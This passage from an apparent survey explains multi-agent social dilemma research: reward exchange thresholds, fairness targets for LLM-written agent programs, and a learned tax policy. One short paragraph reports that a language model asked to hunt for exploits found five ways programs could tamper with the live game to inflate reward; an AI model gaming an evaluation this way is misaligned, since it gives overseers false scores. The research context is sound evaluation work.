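Inequity aversion assumes that a gap in rewards reflects a difference in behaviour. Demir and colleagues show how this assumption can fail when agents start from unequal positions. In their example, two prisoners face a prisoner's dilemma, but one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner exploits the other, the exploiter serves five years and the victim serves three. If we compare only their sentences, the exploiter seems to be the one who deserves sympathy.

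They tested unequal agents in Harvest and in Coins, where two agents collect red and blue coins and each owns one colour. In the standard version of Coins, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. In one unequal version, a high-reward agent gains 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when the other takes one of its coins, while a low-reward agent gains 0.5 and loses 1. Independent learners took coins of both colours and earned an average of zero. If each agent takes half the coins of each colour, its gains and losses cancel.

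In Harvest, with time-outs instead of fines, five high-reward and five low-reward agents shared the map. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind, incurred heavy penalties and eventually stopped moving, while the high-reward agents took the apples. Under social value orientation with the penalty on angles, the two types fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time in time-out. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward agents, since removing a richer agent closes the gap.

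Their main correction measures each agent's trace e against its own range so far:

adjusted trace = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

They also let designers give stronger social preferences to agents whose actions have larger effects. Agents shared estimates with the other agents they could see, so no agent needed access to all rewards. With these changes, both agents in the unequal version of Coins learned to collect only their own colour. In Harvest, low-reward agents stopped singling out high-reward ones.

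The correction removes the incentive to attack an agent just for being better off, but it treats the original inequality as acceptable. If both prisoners cooperate, one serves one year and the other six, yet they count as equally well off under the adjusted measure. An agent that has never earned much has a low personal maximum, so a small gain can make it look well off. Whether that is fair depends on why the agents' ranges differ, which cannot be determined from their rewards alone.

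## Commons Harvest: how much reward agents must share

Clean Up goes wrong when too few agents clean. Commons Harvest goes wrong when agents pick too many apples. It is a version of the apple commons from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that researchers use as a benchmark. Seven agents share a map with four large patches of apples and two small ones. As in the earlier versions, apples are worth 1 each and grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, give these figures for their own, faster version of the game:

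| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.5% | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

A simple model shows why agents pick too many apples. Suppose that picking one more apple now reduces the group's later harvest by L apples, and that n agents share that harvest equally. Picking the apple changes the group's total by 1 − L, but changes the picker's return by only 1 − L/n. When L is between 1 and n, the picker gains even though the group loses. In a group of seven, for example, an agent gains from picking an apple even if doing so reduces the later harvest by six.

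An agent harvesting alone bears the whole loss from overharvesting, and Perolat and colleagues found that such an agent learned to harvest sustainably. In a group, even an agent that understood the problem could not solve it by holding back, because it would give up apples and still suffer from the others' overharvesting.

### Keeping a share and giving away the rest

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy called reward exchange. Before the game, the agents agree that each will keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

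r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

This works like a flat tax that goes straight to the other agents. (A later section covers taxes that a simulated government learns to set.) Unlike the social preferences in the Clean Up experiments, it adds no new reward and only moves game reward between agents. Its effect on incentives is the same as putting a weight w on each other agent's reward, where

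w = (1 − s) / [s(n − 1)]

At s = 1, agents are fully selfish. At s = 1/n, each agent keeps 1/n of its own reward and receives 1/n of each other agent's, so every agent receives the group's average reward. Maximising this team reward also maximises the collective return.

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice, whatever the others do. A high level means a little sharing is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout, an agent does best to cooperate when w is above ½. With two agents, w = (1 − s)/s, which is above ½ when s is below 2/3, so each agent can keep up to two thirds of its reward. The same limit applies to Chicken and the stag hunt with the payoffs given earlier, because their threshold for w is also ½.

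In the linear public goods game, one more unit from agent i changes its own game reward by k/n − 1 and every other agent's by k/n. After transfers, the change in agent i's reward is

s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)(k/n) = k/n − s

Contributing therefore increases an agent's reward after sharing if s is below k/n. With four agents and k = 2, each can keep up to half of its own reward. With 100 agents and the same k, each can keep only 2%, close to the 1% it would keep under a team reward. A team reward always resolves the dilemma because k is above 1, so k/n is above 1/n.

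Cooperation can also increase in stages as s falls. Suppose the pool multiplies the first part of each of four agents' contributions by 3 and anything beyond that by 1.5. The agents contribute the first part when s is below 0.75, but contribute everything only when s is below 0.375.

In the apple model, the same calculation gives a gain of s − L/n from picking one more apple, so an agent does better to leave the apple if s is below L/n.

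### Finding the threshold by training

No formula gives the self-interest level of Commons Harvest itself, because agents can limit their harvesting to any degree and L changes with the state of each patch. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated it in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* by training agents at different values of s and looking for the largest at which the group did about as well as it could.

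The researchers used a curriculum, training in stages of increasing difficulty. One agent first learned the game alone. They then added agents one at a time until there were seven, each keeping all of its own reward. Then they lowered s in steps until the agents had a team reward. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, and they repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

The lone agent collected the most apples. Groups of two to four agents kept the harvest high on all five seeds, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven agents. The larger groups quickly ate all the apples, and none grew back.

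Willis and colleagues deliberately started the sharing stages from these collapsed groups, because if even agents that have learned to overharvest recover at some value of s, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that value. The table shows the average total and standard deviation for values of s near the threshold. The second column shows how much an agent's own apple is worth to it compared with an apple that another agent picks.

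| Share kept (s) | Own apple relative to another's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 1.33 | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

To choose the threshold, Willis and colleagues ran Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with one reference, here the best average. They took the largest s whose average was not significantly worse, with a cut-off of p = 0.1. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The difference is weak evidence that Clean Up needs more sharing, because Clean Up's p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have had the same range.

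The threshold for Commons Harvest is lower than the simple model suggests. If selfish agents hold back in groups of four but not of five, L should be between 4 and 5, and seven agents should hold back with s at about 0.6. The agents' starting point probably explains much of the gap. In a group that already overharvests, another agent soon takes any apple that one leaves, so holding back saves few later apples and L is small. In a separate test, Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only played alone. These groups also learned to cooperate at a value of s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly.

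### Why full sharing was not the best

In both games, the highest average came at the threshold rather than at the lowest values of s. Willis and colleagues suggest that sharing more than the threshold requires makes learning harder, although in theory it should do no harm because it only strengthens the incentive to cooperate.

The first is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. With seven agents and s = 0.29, an agent receives 0.29 for an apple it picks and about 0.12 for one that another agent picks. With a team reward, it receives 0.14 either way, so its reward depends mostly on what the other six agents do.

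The second is the lazy agent problem. Under a team reward, an agent that stands still receives as much as the agents that work, and if the others are doing well, it may never learn that it could contribute. Hughes and colleagues gave this as one reason that simply training agents on the group's reward is ineffective.

In the table, the differences below the threshold are not statistically significant, with p-values between 0.17 and 0.27. Guo and colleagues found a much larger gap in their version of Clean Up, where groups collected 1,780 apples at s = 0.25 and 970 with a team reward.

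Even the recovered groups in Commons Harvest collected less than one agent did alone. With a team reward, all seven agents would have received more if one had harvested while the other six waited in an empty corner.

### When an idle agent improves the total

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in Harvest and found that sometimes one agent never learned to pick apples. The group's total reward was then very high, because only four agents were left to deplete the patches. The agents had not learned restraint, and the idle one got no reward. The paper's main results exclude these runs.

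They also tried multiplying the total by the equality score, but this does not reliably detect the problem. Suppose five active agents strip the map and collect 20 apples each in one run, while in another, four agents collect 100 each and the fifth collects none. The equality scores are 1 and 0.8, so the product is 100 for the first run and 320 for the second. The minimum return does detect the problem, since it is 20 in the first run and 0 in the second.

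Time-outs have a similar effect. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the time-out beam, the groups harvested much less sustainably. *Gossip Agents* (2026) concludes that sustainability in Harvest comes from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint. That is true of selfish agents with a beam, but the groups that recovered under reward exchange did show restraint. Their policies tended to leave apples in a patch where selfish agents took the last one.

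Agents that share reward can also achieve a high total while dividing the work unequally. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus 0.85 times the sum of the others', which has the same effect on incentives as s = 0.23 in a group of five. Totals rose in both Clean Up and Harvest, but equality was extremely low. In Clean Up, no group with a total above 20 had a positive return for every agent.

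Reward exchange can compensate agents for this if the transfers are real payments. In one of Willis and colleagues' Clean Up groups, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. If such a group collected 4,613 apples at s = 0.25 and the other six agents picked equal numbers, the cleaner's game reward would be 0, but after transfers it would have 577 and each harvester would have 673. If the designer uses the transfers only as a training signal, the cleaner still ends up with no apples.

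### A learning failure that looked like a dilemma

The third game that Willis and colleagues tested, Externality Mushrooms, has five agents and four kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, split among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating red seems to be the selfish choice, because an agent that eats green instead gives up 0.6 to raise the group's total by 1.

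Yet reward exchange slightly lowered total reward. Willis and colleagues then combined prosocial policies, under which agents ate more of the prosocial mushrooms, with policies under which they ate fewer. Agents were generally better off with the prosocial policies, and total reward was highest when one agent defected, so the game did not meet their definition of a social dilemma.

Even a fully selfish agent does best to eat green mushrooms, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A green mushroom gives every agent a reward of 0.4 whoever eats it, so an agent that eats green now is also rewarded when others eat green mushrooms later.

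Agents that trained in a group of five from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, because the benefit of eating green ones came many steps later and through other agents' actions. Agents that went through the curriculum first played alone, where they received the full reward of 2 for a green mushroom and 1 for a red one. They learned to eat green mushrooms while these were obviously better, and continued as the group grew. The low total reward without a curriculum was therefore due to a missed opportunity, like the coordination failures described at the start, rather than a conflict of interest.

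Guo and colleagues used slightly different rules and reached a different result. Sharing raised the total from 232 to 415, and they classify the game as a dilemma with a fear motive. But sharing can also help by making a good choice easier to learn. At s = 1/3, an agent immediately receives 0.33 for eating a red mushroom, 0.4 for a green one and 0.5 for a blue one, so the prosocial choices give more immediate reward, although they also take longer to digest. A higher total under reward exchange therefore does not by itself show that the agents' interests conflicted. Training selfish agents with a curriculum is a useful way to check whether they did.

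### How much sharing other games need

Guo and colleagues trained groups in nine games at five levels of reward sharing, set by a weight w that runs from 0 (selfish agents) to 1 (a team reward). They report the smallest w at which groups reached at least 95% of the best total. The table covers six of the games.

| Game | Agents | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 | Smallest sufficient w | Equivalent s |
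|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 7 | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Harvest, closed rooms | 7 | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Coins | 2 | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 1 | 0.20 |

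The Clean Up result agrees with Willis and colleagues' estimate, but the Harvest result does not. On the open map, groups at s = 0.25 collected only two thirds of the best total, while Willis and colleagues' groups had fully recovered by s = 0.29. The two studies used different layouts, training methods and rules for choosing a threshold. At w = 0.75, groups on the open map narrowly missed the 95% mark, by less than the spread between runs. Agents needed to share less reward when the rooms were closed, probably because a greedy agent had to find the entrance to the second room before it could strip that room too.

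The two papers also differ on why agents overharvest. In Willis and colleagues' tests, a selfish policy earned more than a restrained one no matter how many of the other agents were restrained, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Guo and colleagues found that on the open map an agent did better to hold back if all the others did, as in the stag hunt, because a single greedy agent did so much damage that it reduced its own reward too. If Guo and colleagues are right about their version, a credible assurance that the others will hold back could be enough to prevent overharvesting without any transfers.

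The result for Coins matches a simple calculation. An agent that takes the other's coin gains 1 and the other loses 2, so taking it no longer benefits the agent once w reaches ½. Gift Refinement is harder to explain. When an agent gives away a token, the recipient gets three, so giving should benefit the giver once w is above ⅓. Yet agents needed a full team reward, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of strong incentives to free-ride. Given the ⅓ threshold, it is at least as likely that the agents failed to learn the value of giving.

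### Sharing with the agents that matter

Sharing reward equally is wasteful when each agent affects only some of the others. Willis and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with three agents in a ring. Each can either defect and gain 1, or cooperate and give 3 to the next agent.

- With equal shares, half of what the next agent gives away returns to the agent that helped it. Cooperating pays if 3(1 − s)/2 > s, so each agent can keep up to 3/5.
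- If each agent instead sends its whole transfer to the one that helps it, cooperating pays if 3(1 − s) > s, and each can keep up to 3/4.

In a larger ring, the second figure stays at 3/4, but the first falls to 1/3 with seven agents and 3% with 100. Directing the transfers does not help when every agent affects all the others equally. It also does not help in a game where one "tycoon" deals with everyone else, because the tycoon still has to reward each of them.

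Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best set of transfers for games small enough to write out as a table. In one three-player game with unpatterned payoffs, these transfers raised the share that the least selfish agent could keep from 0.364 to 0.487. The number of outcomes doubles with each extra agent, so the method becomes impractical for large groups. Willis and colleagues leave the equivalent calculation for games like Commons Harvest to future work.

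Transfers that maximise the total reward can still divide it in a way that someone finds unfair. Willis and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and triple the first player's payoffs, so that cooperation gives 9 and 3. The minimal transfers leave both players with 6, but the first player could object that it produced three quarters of the total. One proposed solution is to place part of the reward with a neutral third party, which uses an agreed rule to distribute it among players that cooperated. Under one such rule, the players end up with 8 and 4.

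### What reward exchange requires

Reward exchange needs a currency that all agents value equally and an agreement that they cannot break. Some agents may have no reason to accept the agreement. In Chicken, an agent that expects the other to cooperate anyway can get a reward of 4 by defecting, but only 3 under the agreement.

Agents must also be able to check each other's rewards, which those in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments could not do.

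A fixed share can stop sustaining cooperation if the game changes. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant, or adding a constant to each, does not change the self-interest level. But if the gain from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 1 to 1.5 and the benefit of cooperation to the partner stays at 2, the level falls from 0.67 to 0.57, and two agents that each keep 0.6 will start to defect.

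*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reward transfers that adjust automatically. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. If a defector steadily gets 4 by exploiting a cooperator that gets 1, the transfer leaves the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 4. Cooperating is then the better choice for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The scheme depends on honest reports, because a defector that understated its reward would give up less.

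None of these calculations includes anyone outside the agreement. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits, which would give each nation less reason to overfish and also protect the fish for others. The same arrangement between competing shops like those described earlier would keep prices high for customers.

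## Coding agents told to maximise the total or the minimum

Reward exchange is meant for agents that each have their own policy and reward. If one program controls every agent, no agent can defect, and the designer only has to decide what the program should achieve. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes such a system, in which a language model writes the program. A follow-up experiment later in 2026 used the system to compare the collective return and the minimum return as targets.

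### One program for all the agents

The language model writes a Python function that takes the state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action. All the agents run the same function, but they can behave differently because their numbers differ. The function can read the whole map, including every agent's position. After a safety check and a 50-step trial run, the system plays several full games with the function, gives the model the results and prompts it for a better version. The model gets no further training, so only the function changes.

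In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the prompt asked for the highest reward per agent, which for a fixed number of agents is the same as the highest total. In some runs the model saw only the average reward after each attempt. In others it also saw efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. With these extra measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs for Clean Up earned 2.75 per step instead of 1.79, and equality rose from 0.13 to 0.54, although the prompt never asked for equality. (There were only three runs per setting, and their ranges overlapped.)

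The proposed explanation is that a low average reward can result from either too little cleaning or too much. Too little leaves the orchard bare, while too much wastes reward, because each cleaning shot deducts 1 from an agent's reward in this version of the game. The average alone doesn't show whether agents should clean more or less, but low sustainability indicates too little cleaning and low equality indicates too much. Measuring equality can therefore help raise the total reward even when equality is not a goal.

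### A second model redesigns the system

The follow-up added a supervisor, Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the programming model's instructions, its feedback, its library of helper functions and settings such as the number of revisions. After each change, the supervisor ran the system and scored the resulting program on the target. It kept the change if the score beat the previous best and otherwise undid it.

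The supervisor's own instructions were the same in every run except for the names of the game and the target. They suggested many kinds of change, including assigning roles to agents, but did not mention taking turns.

Eight of the 12 runs used Clean Up with ten agents, with two runs for each combination of target and programming model (Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6). The other four used Gathering with four agents and targeted only the total, with two runs for each programming model. The table compares the Clean Up results with the unmodified system and with GEPA, an automated method that rewrites only the prompt and had a similar computing budget. Output is the collective return per step, and the minimum is the lowest return of any agent over 1,000 steps.

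| Programming model | System | Target | Output | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Unmodified | – | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini | GEPA | Total | 1.34 | −0.10 | −149 |
| Gemini | GEPA | Minimum | 1.76 | 0.90 | 143 |
| Gemini | Supervisor | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini | Supervisor | Minimum | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Sonnet | Unmodified | – | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Sonnet | GEPA | Total | 1.04 | −0.59 | −164 |
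| Sonnet | GEPA | Minimum | −0.63 | 0.77 | −147 |
| Sonnet | Supervisor | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet | Supervisor | Minimum | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini and the supervisor, targeting the minimum instead of the total reduced output by about 1% and raised the poorest agent's return by 501, to 8% below the average of 316. The drop in output may be noise, because each target had only two runs and those runs differed by more than 1%. The better run reached 3.25 when targeting the total and 3.19 when targeting the minimum, which puts the other two at about 3.15 and 3.13.

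When told to maximise the total, both programming models left the poorest agent worse off than in the unmodified system. The equality score still rose, from 0.17 to 0.55 with Gemini, mainly because its formula divides the gaps between agents by the total, which had grown much larger. Someone who tracked only equality would have wrongly concluded that the poorest agent was doing better.

The minimum is also a noisy target. In one Gemini run, identical settings gave a minimum of 295 on one set of random seeds and 100 on another, so the supervisor raised the number of test games from 5 to 12.

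The programs can alter the live game, so high scores could come from tampering. When *Beyond Scalar Rewards* asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five, which multiplied reward by up to 59 and also improved the social measures. An inspection of the final systems from all 12 follow-up runs found no such tampering.

### Fixed cleaners and rotating duty

In the best Gemini run that targeted the total, the number of cleaners ranged from two, when waste covered 5% of the river or less, to all ten, when it covered more than 35%. The program always assigned the lowest-numbered agents first, so agents 0 and 1 cleaned throughout. Output was 3.25, and the poorest agent lost 182.

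Sharing the cleaning doesn't change the total as long as the same amount gets done, so replacing a simple fixed assignment with a fairer one doesn't help a system that maximises the total.

In all four runs that targeted the minimum, the supervisor told the programming model to share the cleaning. It did so in none of the four that targeted the total. Three of the four minimum runs used timed rotation, which we can write as follows:

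agent i cleans at step t if (i + ⌊t/T⌋) mod n < c

Here n is the number of agents, c is the number of cleaners needed at once and T is the length of a shift. The term ⌊t/T⌋ is the number of shifts completed so far, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose there are four agents, numbered 0 to 3, with one cleaner at a time and shifts of 50 steps.

| Steps | Completed shifts | Agent on duty |
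|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–99 | 1 | 3 |
| 100–149 | 2 | 2 |
| 150–199 | 3 | 1 |

At step 200, four shifts are complete and agent 0 is on duty again. Suppose that in each shift the cleaner loses 20 and each of the others gains 30. An episode of 1,000 steps has 20 shifts, so each agent cleans in five and eats in fifteen.

| | Agent 0 | Each other agent | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
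| Agent 0 always cleans | −400 | 600 | 1,400 | 0.46 |
| Duty rotates | 350 | 350 | 1,400 | 1 |

The example leaves out walking time between the river and the orchard, which makes very short shifts wasteful. Very long shifts can leave the last round unfinished when the episode ends. The best Gemini program used 50-step shifts with three of the ten agents on duty, spaced along the river to shorten their walks. A full round took 500 steps, so every agent completed two rounds and cleaned for 300 steps in total. Output was 3.19, equality 0.98 and the minimum 296.

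One of the two Sonnet runs also used rotation, with two cleaners at a time. Its output was 2.93 and its minimum 154, but equality was only 0.83 even though every agent had the same number of shifts. In the other run, all ten agents cleaned together when waste passed 22% of the river and went back to eating when it fell below 8%. The minimum was higher, at 200, but output must have been only about 2.21, since the two runs averaged 2.57. Most of Sonnet's loss of output under the minimum target therefore came from this run. The proposed explanation is that Sonnet had more trouble than Gemini turning strategic hints into complex coordination.

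The programming models got the idea of rotation from the supervisor, which wrote a rotation formula into the prompt and warned that a policy under which eight agents earn 200 and two lose 100 is terrible. It also added an alert that appeared whenever the poorest agent's return was negative. The supervisor added such measures only when the target was the minimum. If the target had made no difference, the chance that the four runs with a fairness mechanism would be the four minimum runs was 1 in 70. This is fairly strong evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, the supervisor in every run, but weak evidence about other supervisors.

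### When everyone cleaned and nobody ate

A smaller programming model, Gemma 4 26B, failed completely in the unmodified system. Its program made all ten agents fire the cleaning beam constantly and never collect apples. Each agent lost 1 per step, so output was −10 and every agent finished at −1,000. The equality score was still a perfect 1 because the losses were identical, but the failure shows in both the output and the minimum.

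| Gemma in Clean Up | Output | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −10.0 | 1.00 | −1,000 |
| Supervisor, targeting the total | 0.87 | −1.11 | −371 |
| Supervisor, targeting the minimum | 1.71 | 0.94 | 137 |

Surprisingly, targeting the minimum also produced nearly twice as much output as targeting the total. The minimum target may have pushed the supervisor towards an explicit schedule, which a weak programming model could follow more easily than general advice about efficiency. GEPA with Gemini showed the same pattern, where output was 1.76 under the minimum target and 1.34 under the total. But GEPA with Sonnet showed the opposite, and Gemma had only one run per target, so this is still a hypothesis that needs testing.

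### Why Gathering needed no fairness target

In Gathering, targeting the total was enough to produce nearly equal returns.

| Programming model | System | Output | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Unmodified | 2.04 | 0.90 | 412 |
| Gemini | Supervisor, targeting the total | 2.49 | 0.98 | 582 |
| Sonnet | Unmodified | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Supervisor, targeting the total | 2.52 | 0.96 | 576 |

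The best programs gave each agent the part of the map it could reach before any other agent. Within its territory, an agent went to whichever apple it could collect soonest, counting both the walk and the time until the apple grew back. No agent fired the beam, since removing another agent would have lowered the total.

The follow-up attributes the difference between the games to who has to give up reward to help the group. Cleaning lowers the cleaner's own reward but benefits everyone, so a program can reach a high total by making a few agents do it. Gathering has no such job. Apples grow back on a fixed timer wherever they are, so an idle agent leaves apples uncollected, and the highest total requires all four agents to be busy.

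*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found a similar effect in neural networks when a task took more effort for some agents than for others. Two of four agents in Clean Up always started near the orchard and the other two near the waste. When the agents trained on the collective objective, one that started near the orchard monopolised the apples and one that started near the waste mostly cleaned. A training method that accounted for fairness gave all four similar returns and the highest minimum return.

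Agents that face the same burdens can still earn unequal rewards if their program is poor. The unmodified Sonnet program for Gathering had an equality score of 0.54, as did a simple hand-written program in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that sent each of ten agents to the nearest apple. The explanation also doesn't extend easily to every game without a cleaning job. In Commons Harvest, a group can collect more when some agents stand idle, so a program that targeted the total might leave some with nothing even though all face the same burdens. A better predictor of inequality may be whether the highest total requires some agents to earn less than others.

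### If agents could skip their turn

The Clean Up results prove that an outcome in this game can be both efficient and fair. That is useful to anyone who controls all the agents, such as a warehouse operator with its own robots. The results do not show that self-interested agents would find such an outcome or keep to it. An agent on cleaning duty still has an incentive to free-ride. In the four-agent example, skipping a shift turns a loss of 20 into a gain of 30, and all four agents share any later fall in the harvest.

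Independent learners can fail to take turns even when doing so would suit them all. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had Q-learners compete repeatedly for a resource worth 100 to an agent that reached it alone. Agents that tied got much less, and if all arrived together they got nothing. With three or more agents, the average reward was over 92% of the highest, which made the group look fair, but on one measure of turn-taking the learners scored 7–35% below agents that moved at random. With two agents, one monopolised the resource. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose simple learners and note that a stronger algorithm might do better.

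Giving every agent the same language model does not solve the problem either. In the *OpenSocialJax* trials, five copies of a model each played for their own reward, and for nearly every model, fewer agents shared the cleaning as the trials went on. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest returns and one of the most even distributions, without being given a fairness target. But when it played alongside four other models, those that cleaned least gained most, while Claude did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than in a team of its own copies.

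Written programs are also vulnerable if each user can choose a different one. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write thousands of strategies, instructing them to be selfish in some and to serve the group in others. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In a public goods game with k = 2, groups of four ended at 65% on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%). Groups of 64, where the incentive to withhold is stronger, ended at 4%, with 89% of users choosing a selfish strategy.

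## A learned tax policy over self-interested workers

Selfish strategies spread among the simulated users because withholding brought higher rewards. A designer can change the rewards for selfish behaviour without making agents less selfish, as governments do with taxes. In the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2020 and published in revised form in 2022, simulated workers learn to maximise their own utility. A simulated government, the planner, learns tax rates that maximise a measure of the group's welfare. Unlike the fixed share in reward exchange, the planner's rates can differ between incomes and change every year, and the workers cannot opt out.

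### What the workers maximise

Four workers move around a grid (ten in a larger version). They can gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's building skill, which never changes. Every action costs labour: 0.21 for moving or gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. A worker's utility is

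u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the worker's coins after tax, L is its total labour so far and η is 0.23. At each step, its reward is the change in u. One more coin adds about 0.59 to the utility of a worker that has 10 coins, but only 0.20 if it has 1,000.

Taxes can discourage work because labour lowers a worker's utility. Suppose a worker with 1,000 coins already has the materials for a house that would earn it 20 more. Without tax, those 20 coins would raise the worker's utility by about 4.1, while the labour of building would lower it by 2.1. The planner returns all tax revenue to the workers in equal shares, so at a 50% tax rate the worker keeps 10 coins and gets back 2.5 of the 10 it paid. These 12.5 coins add about 2.5 to its utility, which is still more than the labour takes away. At 75%, the worker ends up with only 8.75 of the 20 coins, which add about 1.8, so it does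 better not to build.

This creates a trade-off between equality and productivity, the total number of coins earned. Higher taxes move more coins from rich to poor workers but leave fewer coins to share. Without taxes, productivity was highest and equality lowest. Low-skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled bought them and built houses, although nobody had assigned these roles.

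### Learning on two levels

An episode consists of ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner uses seven income brackets from the US federal tax schedule, with one coin standing for $1,000. Each year proceeds as follows:

1. The planner chooses a tax rate for each bracket, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It sees the workers' coins and materials and the state of the market, but not their skills or labour.
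2. The workers, who can see the rates, gather, trade and build for 100 steps.
3. At the end of the year, they pay tax on what they earned and receive equal shares of the revenue.

The planner's reward at each step is the change in welfare since the previous step. The workers and the planner both use neural networks and keep learning during the same episodes.

In principle, the planner should evaluate a tax schedule only after the workers have fully adapted to it. Training the workers from scratch for every possible schedule would take far too long, so the planner and workers learn at the same time. This makes training unstable, because changing the tax rates changes which actions earn the workers the most reward, and as the workers change their behaviour, the same rates produce a different level of welfare.

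Untrained workers make this worse. Most of their actions take labour and earn nothing, so they can learn to do nothing, especially if the planner is trying very high tax rates. A planner that learns from such workers gets misleading evidence about the effects of its taxes.

Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties one at a time. The workers first trained without taxes, while labour costs rose gradually to their full level. They then trained for another billion steps with taxes, while the cap on tax rates rose from 10% to 100%. Early in this phase the planner had to choose rates largely at random, so the workers learned to respond to many schedules before it began to optimise. When the planner started optimising too soon, it failed to improve. Even with these precautions, welfare fell at first and swung widely before it settled above the level of the other tax systems.

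### Two welfare targets

The researchers trained planners on two targets. One was the equality score, corrected for group size, times productivity. The other was a weighted sum of the workers' utilities:

welfare = Σᵢ ωᵢuᵢ, with ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ

The weights sum to 1. If two workers have 100 and 300 coins, the poorer worker's utility has a weight of ¾ and the richer worker's has a weight of ¼. Zheng and colleagues call this target utilitarian, although a plain utilitarian sum would weight both workers' utilities equally.

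Labour also lowers the weighted sum, whereas the product depends only on coins. A tax schedule that led everyone to work much longer for slightly more money would raise the product even if it lowered every worker's utility.

### Comparison with other taxes

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no tax, with US federal rates (from 10% in the lowest bracket to 37% in the highest) and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the marginal rate, the tax on the next coin, at income z:

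rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z, relative to the average for everyone. The number a measures how quickly earners become scarcer above z. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share of it that workers keep rises by 1%. For example, if G is 0.2 and a is 1.5, the tax rate is 38% at an elasticity of 0.87 and 15% at an elasticity of 3.

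In Zheng and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11% compared with no tax, so the product of the two rose by about 31%. The Saez formula came second. The learned taxes' gains over the Saez formula were smaller in the 2022 version, and smaller still with ten workers.

| Gain over the Saez formula | 2020, four workers | 2022, four workers | 2022, ten workers |
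|---|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 16% | 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted sum of utilities | – | 8% | 2% |

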